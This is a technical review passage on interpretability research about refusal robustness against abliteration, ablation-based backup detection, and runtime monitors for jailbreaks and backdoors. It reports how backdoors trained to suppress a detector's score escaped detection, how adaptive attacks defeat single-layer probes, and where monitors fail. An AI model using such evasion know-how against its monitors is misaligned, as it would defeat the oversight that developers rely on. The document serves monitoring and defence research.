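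Xie and colleagues describe the trained model as rebuilding its refusal, which would be self-repair instilled deliberately by training. The success rates can't confirm this, because the model may instead have learned to represent refusal along several directions. Removing one would then leave the others in place, and the model would not need to rebuild anything.

Changing the wording of refusals can have a similar effect. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained models to open with a neutral overview of the topic, then refuse, then give an ethical reason (*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*). Abliteration, which removes the refusal direction from a model's weights, reduced the refusal rate of the ordinary Llama-2-7B from 100% to 21%, but that of the retrained version only to 93%. Results were similar for two small Qwen models.

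In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) compared versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had received different safety measures during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The versions used different combinations of safe data, rewritten unsafe text, harmfulness tags and example refusals. The version trained on only safe data and rewritten text initially refused more harmful requests than any other, but lost many of those refusals after the researchers removed a refusal direction. The version that combined all the measures lost the fewest. The researchers infer from the refusal counts that the combination spreads safety more widely through the model, but they did not measure this directly and tested only 50 harmful prompts.

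### Would sturdier refusal flatten the profile?

Such training would plausibly flatten layer-importance profiles, but the four papers mainly report rates of refusal or harmful answers, not the effect of skipping each layer. The closest evidence is the slower rise in harmful answers that Huang and colleagues found, but they disabled many heads together and used only harmful prompts.

Spreading refusal over more layers would flatten the profile even without self-repair. Suppose refusal leads compliance by 8 logits because four layers add 2 each. If training spreads the same lead over 16 layers that add 0.5 each, the highest value in the profile falls from 2 to 0.5. A classifier could still add up the 16 small effects, but if every layer has the same amount of independent noise, the sum's signal-to-noise ratio would be half what it was with four layers.

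Self-repair trained in by a method such as DeepRefusal could damage the monitor more, especially if it developed only on harmful prompts. Huang and colleagues disabled heads only while training on harmful requests, so their method might well produce more repair on harmful prompts than on benign ones. In the worked example, suppose training raises the repair fraction on harmful prompts from 0.7 to 0.85 and leaves it at 0.7 on benign ones. Both classes then have a mean effect of 0.3, and the AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.50, so this layer is no longer useful to the monitor even though the model has become safer.

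The contrast between refusals and ordinary answers could also grow if refusals came to have very flat profiles while ordinary answers kept their peaks. A retrained classifier might then separate plainly harmful prompts from benign ones more easily than before. This may not apply to jailbreaks that still succeed against the sturdier model, because they avoid the refusal. Their profiles could resemble those of ordinary answers or show traces of a partly suppressed refusal.

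The distances between a model's internal vectors also aren't enough to determine when compensation makes a monitor fail. Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between the average final vectors for harmful and benign prompts.

| Model | Ordinary | Ordinary, direction removed | Retrained | Retrained, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 112.0 | 83.3 | 74.6 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100.9 | 67.0 | 79.6 | 71.9 |
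| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.3 | 47.5 | 75.0 | 65.0 |

They argue that the retrained models keep refusing because removing the direction reduces the distance between the averages less. But with the direction removed, the retrained Llama has the smallest distance of the four Llama versions and still refuses 93% of harmful requests. The ordinary Llama with the direction removed has a larger distance and refuses 21%. The distance is therefore a poor guide to how firmly a model refuses, and predicting an ablation profile from it would be risky.

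Extended refusals create a more immediate problem for LLMScan, which uses only the answer's first token. In an example from Abu Shairah and colleagues, the retrained model refuses a request about phishing with an answer that begins "Email spoofing involves", which could also begin a helpful answer. LLMScan would then measure how skipping a layer changes the logit of a word about the topic, and the refusal would come too late for the profile to measure it directly.

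## Which measurements recover what single-layer ablation hides?

A useless layer, a dormant backup and one of two duplicate layers can all have a total effect of zero when a monitor skips one layer at a time. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the measurement, for example by removing a second component or by stopping later components from reacting. Each change corrects a different distortion, and several need far too many runs for a monitor to use them on every prompt.

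### Ablating each component twice

*Conditional Co-Ablation*, a July 2026 paper by Gong, Lu and colleagues, starts from a "primary set" of components already found to matter. The method ablates every other component once in the intact model and once with the primary set missing, then ranks these components by how much larger the effect of ablating them is without the primary set.

Suppose a model has to choose between "Mary" and "John". Component P gives "Mary" a lead of 2.0 logits. Component B adds nothing when P is present but adds 1.5 logits to Mary's lead when P is missing. Component N has no effect in either case.

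| Components missing | Lead of "Mary" |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| P | 1.5 |
| B | 2.0 |
| N | 2.0 |
| P and B | 0 |
| P and N | 1.5 |

Ablating B or N alone changes nothing. When P is removed, ablating B causes a drop of 1.5 and ablating N still changes nothing, which identifies B as the backup.

The actual method uses every logit. Let v be the list of logit changes that an ablation causes, and p the intact model's probabilities. The size of the effect is

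E(v) = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ pᵢvᵢ

This is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by probability. If every logit changes by the same amount, E is 0, because the softmax function gives the same probabilities as before. The score of a component u is

score(u) = E(effect of ablating u with the primary set missing) − E(effect of ablating u in the intact model)

with each E averaged over the prompts. In the example, "Mary" starts with a probability of 0.88, so B scores 0.88 × 0.12 × 1.5² = 0.24 and N scores 0. Because E squares the changes, a high score doesn't show whether a component helps or hurts the right answer.

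### Why the intact model can hide a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are impossible to find from measurements of single components in the intact model. Their proof constructs a small model with the output

logits = base + [q + (1 − q)a]w

Here w is a fixed change in the logits, a is the backup's activation, and q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is missing. The model also contains an irrelevant component that has the same activation as the backup but does not appear in the formula.

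1. When q = 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of a. The backup and the irrelevant component both have an activation of 1, ablating either one changes nothing, and the output's gradient with respect to each is zero.
2. Any score that depends only on a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect must therefore be the same for both.
3. When q = 0, the bracket equals a. Ablating the backup now removes w, while ablating the irrelevant component still changes nothing.

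A layer-importance profile consists of single-ablation effects, so the proof applies to it. The proof shows that such cases can exist, but not how common they are in trained models. It also leaves out information about how components relate, such as whether two tend to be active together.

A second proof shows that ablating B with P already missing measures B's effect alone plus the interaction between the two components. The interaction is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects, which for P and B is 2.0 − (0.5 + 0) = 1.5. B's effect alone is 0, so its effect with P missing is 0 + 1.5 = 1.5.

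With three components in the primary set, seven interactions link them to a candidate: three involve one primary component, three involve two, and one involves all three. The change in the candidate's effect is exactly the sum of all seven, so two ablations per candidate are enough to measure the total. Positive and negative interactions can cancel in that total, and the method can't separate them.

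### The indirect-object heads again

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the name movers and backup heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2 small. The correct name's logit was on average 2.57 higher than the other name's, and removing the three name movers reduced this gap by only 0.28.

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
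| 8 known backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate losses. The name movers' direct effect in the intact model is 2.52, about nine times the total effect of removing them.

The paper attributes the recovery to the eight backups, whose direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. But the combined contribution of the other 133 heads rises slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39. Those heads include negative heads, which normally suppress the right name, so some of this repair is probably anti-erasure.

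The next table shows how well each score ranks the eight known backups above the other 133 heads. All eight are in the last three layers, so a score can do well just by favouring late heads. The right-hand column removes that advantage by comparing only heads in those layers.

| Score | AUC, all heads | AUC, last three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.603 | 0.691 |
| AtP*, an estimate based on gradients | 0.665 | 0.739 |
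| Activity correlated with the name movers | 0.93 | 0.776 |
| Attention to the right name | 0.96 | 0.788 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 | 0.909 |

Conditional co-ablation is much better at finding the known backup heads than AtP*, the strongest of the standard importance scores that Gong and colleagues computed on the intact model. Correlated activity and attention, which require no ablation, do about as well as conditional co-ablation across all heads but much worse within the last three layers. Even conditional co-ablation places only four of the eight known backups in its top eight.

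The choice of primary set matters. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those closest to the name movers in depth and in the damage they caused. With these as the primary set, the AUC averaged about 0.40, so damaging the model by a similar amount isn't enough to expose the backups.

They also tested whether the eight top-ranked heads were responsible for the repair. After removing the name movers, they fixed those heads' outputs at their values from the intact run, and the right name's lead fell by a further 0.90. However, the lead fell by 1.36 in the same test on the eight heads that AtP* ranked highest, although none of them is a known backup. A large drop in this test shows that a set of heads matters after the ablation, but not that they are the backups.

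### No test on refusal

None of the paper's tasks involves refusal or harmful prompts. Apart from the indirect-object task, the experiments measure how well models continue repeated sequences of random tokens. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are trained to refuse, but the paper tests them only on these random sequences.

The evidence outside the known backup circuit is also weaker. Across 12 tests in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between a head's score and the repair it carried was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the highest-scoring heads along with the primary set did more damage than removing random heads. But in three of those models, removing heads chosen by ordinary single ablation did even more damage.

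To apply the method to refusal, a researcher would need a primary set, and attempts to find a single component that refusal depends on have mostly failed. The researcher could use a whole layer as the primary set, but the main experiments ablate only attention heads.

### A behaviour with no compact backup

Redundancy in one behaviour doesn't imply redundancy in another. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how four models with up to 4 billion parameters choose between living and non-living nouns. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" suggests a word such as "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" suggests "storm". They scored each prompt by the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average for several hundred nouns for things.

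The signals on the 20 connections between components with the highest estimated importance were replaced with signals from the paired prompt. This removed at least 94% of the difference between the two prompts in every model, even though the rest of the model could still change in response. The most damaging other set of 20 connections tested removed 42% of the difference.

They then looked for a backup by deleting connections and repeating the search. After they deleted the top 20 connections, the best new circuit recovered less than 6% of the behaviour. After they deleted the whole original circuit, the best new one recovered at most 0.04%.

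Punzo and colleagues don't rule out redundancy spread over very many connections, which a search for compact circuits could miss. Their result may also depend on where they cut. One of the highest-ranked connections carries the embedding into the first MLP, which seems to prepare information about the verb for later components. A backup might need the same information and fail along with the main circuit. In the indirect-object experiments, by contrast, the ablated heads were near the end of the computation, and the backups still had access to the names.

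### What other corrections remove

Other corrections target particular distortions in an ablation measurement. None of them removes every distortion.

| Measurement | Distortion it removes | What it still misses or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect, with later components frozen | Repair and breakage in later components | Influence through later layers, and the normal cancelling of signals |
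| Frozen normalisation | Rescaling of the logits | Reactions of later heads and MLPs |
| Mean, resample or optimal ablation | Some of the damage from an unnatural input | Compensation for the lost information |
| Calibrated dose | Differences in ablation strength between prompts | Compensation at that dose |
| AtP* | Gradients that cancel and make a component look unimportant | Backups that are dormant in the intact model |
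| Shapley value | Underestimates of components that duplicate each other | Whether a component is active or only a backup |

Direct effects take the least compute to measure, because one normal run gives them for all 32 layers. Their main weakness is that they include a signal in full even if a later layer always cancels it.

Gong and colleagues froze normalisation by reusing the divisors from the intact run at every normalising step. This raised the AUC of conditional co-ablation from 0.941 to 0.983. The known backup heads kept about 81% of their increase in effect, so rescaling had not created the signal but had mostly added unrelated changes in other heads.

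The choice of replacement also affected the results. Using average outputs instead of zeros raised the AUC from 0.603 to 0.753 for single ablation and from 0.941 to 0.974 for conditional co-ablation. Of the four replacements tested, zero ablation, which layer skipping uses, gave the lowest score for both methods. Optimal ablation uses the constant output that minimises the model's average loss. This avoids needless damage, but later components could compensate especially well for that constant.

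A calibrated dose removes the same amount of signal on every prompt. Gong and colleagues did not match doses between prompts, but when they removed 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the name movers' output, the backups' outputs grew by 4%, 8%, 11% and 15% respectively. The backups respond gradually, with no sign of a threshold. Ahmad and colleagues had found only weak responses in these heads, but they exchanged the two names, which may have left the backups' main trigger in place.

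AtP*, which Kramár and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses gradients to estimate each component's influence instead of ablating each one separately. A gradient adds up a component's influence along every path to the output. If one path raises a logit and another lowers it by almost as much, the total is close to zero and the component looks unimportant. AtP* repeats the calculation while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, so the same cancellation can't hide the component every time.

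AtP* still reached an AUC of only 0.665 in the intact GPT-2 small, but the difference between its scores with and without the name movers reached an AUC of 0.938. Comparing the two conditions therefore reveals the backups better than scoring the intact model alone, and gradients can make the comparison with less computation. For this 12-layer model, the gradient-based comparison takes roughly 24 forward and 24 backward passes, while conditional co-ablation takes 283 forward passes.

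A Shapley value is the average effect of removing a component over every possible order of removal. In the example with "Mary" and "John", removing P has an effect of 0.5 if it goes first and 2.0 if B is already missing, for an average of 1.25. B's average is (0 + 1.5) / 2 = 0.75. The two values add up to the full joint effect of 2.0. But B gets a value of 0.75 even though it contributes nothing in the intact model. With 32 layers, most orders of removal also involve models missing so many layers that their outputs may be meaningless.

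### From 33 runs to 529

A 32-layer model has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs of layers. Testing every pair adds 496 runs to the 33 in an ordinary profile, bringing the total to 529 per prompt. Testing every group of three would add another 4,960. Computing exact Shapley values would require testing all 4.3 billion combinations of layers, although researchers can estimate the values from a sample of removal orders, each of which takes about 32 runs.

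If one layer is chosen in advance as the primary set, conditional co-ablation needs only 64 runs: one with the model intact, one without the primary layer, and two for each of the other 31 layers. It would then find the backups for that layer only.

Skipping a layer doesn't affect the layers before it, so a monitor can save some computation by storing the intermediate vectors and restarting each run at the first skipped layer. All the single and pair ablations would then take about as much computation as 172 full runs.

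This would still be slow. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun found that LLMScan took 11–25 seconds per prompt to do 65–113 runs on one type of GPU. That is about 0.2 seconds per run, so 172 runs would take over half a minute. On a faster GPU, LLMScan took 4.7 seconds per prompt with a 14-billion-parameter model.

Computing time matters much less in an offline audit, which a developer would run once for each version of a model. Gong and colleagues scored all 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B on 48 prompts in six minutes on a single GPU. The method also needs little data. In GPT-2 small, 16 unlabelled prompts gave an AUC of 0.931, almost as high as with 96.

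An audit could improve a monitor without making it much slower. If the audit found ten pairs of layers that compensate for each other when the model refuses, the monitor could skip each pair together as well as each layer separately, which would take 43 runs per prompt instead of 33. This design appears to be untested. It also wouldn't correct the profile of an individual prompt, because the audit measures average compensation and repair varies widely between prompts. The developer would have to repeat the audit after every update.

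### Monitors that leave the model intact

A monitor can avoid ablation-induced repair entirely by reading the model's internal vectors during a normal run. Min, Pham and Sun designed their fingerprint detector partly in response to LLMScan's cost and its need for labelled examples of each attack. (Sun is also a co-author of LLMScan.) Their detector works in four steps:

1. It takes the residual stream at the prompt's last token and subtracts the vector before each layer from the vector after it. The difference is what that layer added.
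2. It compares every entry in the difference with that entry's mean and standard deviation on 200 ordinary prompts. An entry of 0.20 counts as five standard deviations if the mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.02.
3. It combines these deviations into one number per layer, and then into one score for the prompt. The second step allows for layers whose deviations tend to rise and fall together.
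4. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold chosen so that about 10% of ordinary prompts would be above it.

The detector needs no examples of attacks and slows the model by less than 0.1%. The table compares it with LLMScan on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. DAN prompts tell the model to act as an AI without rules, and the role-play prompts are a milder version.

| Prompts | Fingerprint AUC | LLMScan AUC | Share caught by the fingerprint |
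|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.864–0.976 | 0.991–1.000 | 66–99% |
| DAN | 0.927–1.000 | 1.000 | 92–100% |
| Role-play | 0.896–0.979 | 1.000 | 62–100% |
| Harmful requests with no attack | 0.647–0.937 | 0.981–0.999 | 27–92% |

LLMScan was at least as accurate in all 16 comparisons, so its extra runs and labelled examples improved detection. The average gap was largest in Llama-3-8B (0.16) and smallest in Qwen2.5-14B (0.03).

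These tests also fill a gap in LLMScan's original evaluation, which used ordinary instructions as the normal class. LLMScan separated jailbreaks from these instructions almost perfectly, so it can do more than tell refusals from compliance. But the jailbreaks also differ from ordinary instructions in wording and topic, so the scores don't show that LLMScan detects harm. For harmful requests without a jailbreak, it may be detecting refusal.

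The fingerprint detector has a similar problem, because it may respond partly to an attack's wording. GCG and DAN prompts deviated most in the first few layers, which Min, Pham and Sun attribute to unusual patterns of tokens. In the jailbreak tests, the detector also flagged 13–22% of ordinary prompts instead of the intended 10%. The 200 calibration prompts have to match the model's actual use, and a set of general instructions did not work for email or programming questions.

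The detector also looks for backdoors. Min, Pham and Sun tested it against an attacker who trains a backdoor to keep the fingerprint score low. In the strongest version of this attack, 4%, 16.5% and 76.5% of triggered prompts escaped detection for three types of backdoor. A version that monitored only one layer missed at least 90% of triggered prompts for all three types. They did not test jailbreak prompts written to evade the detector.

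### Probes at several depths

In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues build a supervised detector called Sentinel. They first train a small probe on the last-token vector at each layer. They then keep five to eight layers whose probes are accurate but respond differently to various kinds of rewording, and train one classifier on the vectors from those layers. Sentinel uses the model's normal run and takes about 50 milliseconds per prompt.

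Sentinel flagged 91% of the prompts in a collection called PIJ, compared with 67–72% for three other detectors that use a model's internals. PIJ contains only jailbreak prompts, so this result doesn't measure false alarms. On another dataset, which mixes several kinds of text, Sentinel's accuracy was about 0.84 for every model, but its AUC was only 0.60–0.78. The training data may be part of the reason, since the harmful examples were 1,000 sexually explicit image descriptions and the benign ones were 1,000 descriptions of scenes at home.

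Using several layers made evasion harder. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector always defeated a single-layer version, after an average of 13 optimisation steps, but succeeded at most 58% of the time against the full detector. Liu, He and colleagues explain that changes to a prompt that lower the harm signal in early layers often raise it in later ones. The full detector can still miss more than half of such attacks, so it can't be a model's only defence.

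### Reading a signal and testing its effect

Neither detector removes a component, so later layers have no damage to repair. Suppression that occurs in the intact model still affects the vectors, but it is part of how the model normally processes the prompt.

Probing provides only correlational evidence. A probe can separate harmful from benign prompts using information that the model never uses to choose its answer. Liu, He and colleagues accept this limit and treat their probes' accuracy only as evidence that the two kinds of prompt are separable.

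Ablating a layer gives causal evidence about whether that layer affects the output. But an ablation monitor still learns from labelled examples which profiles go with dangerous prompts, just as a probe learns which vectors do, so its evidence that a prompt is dangerous is correlational.
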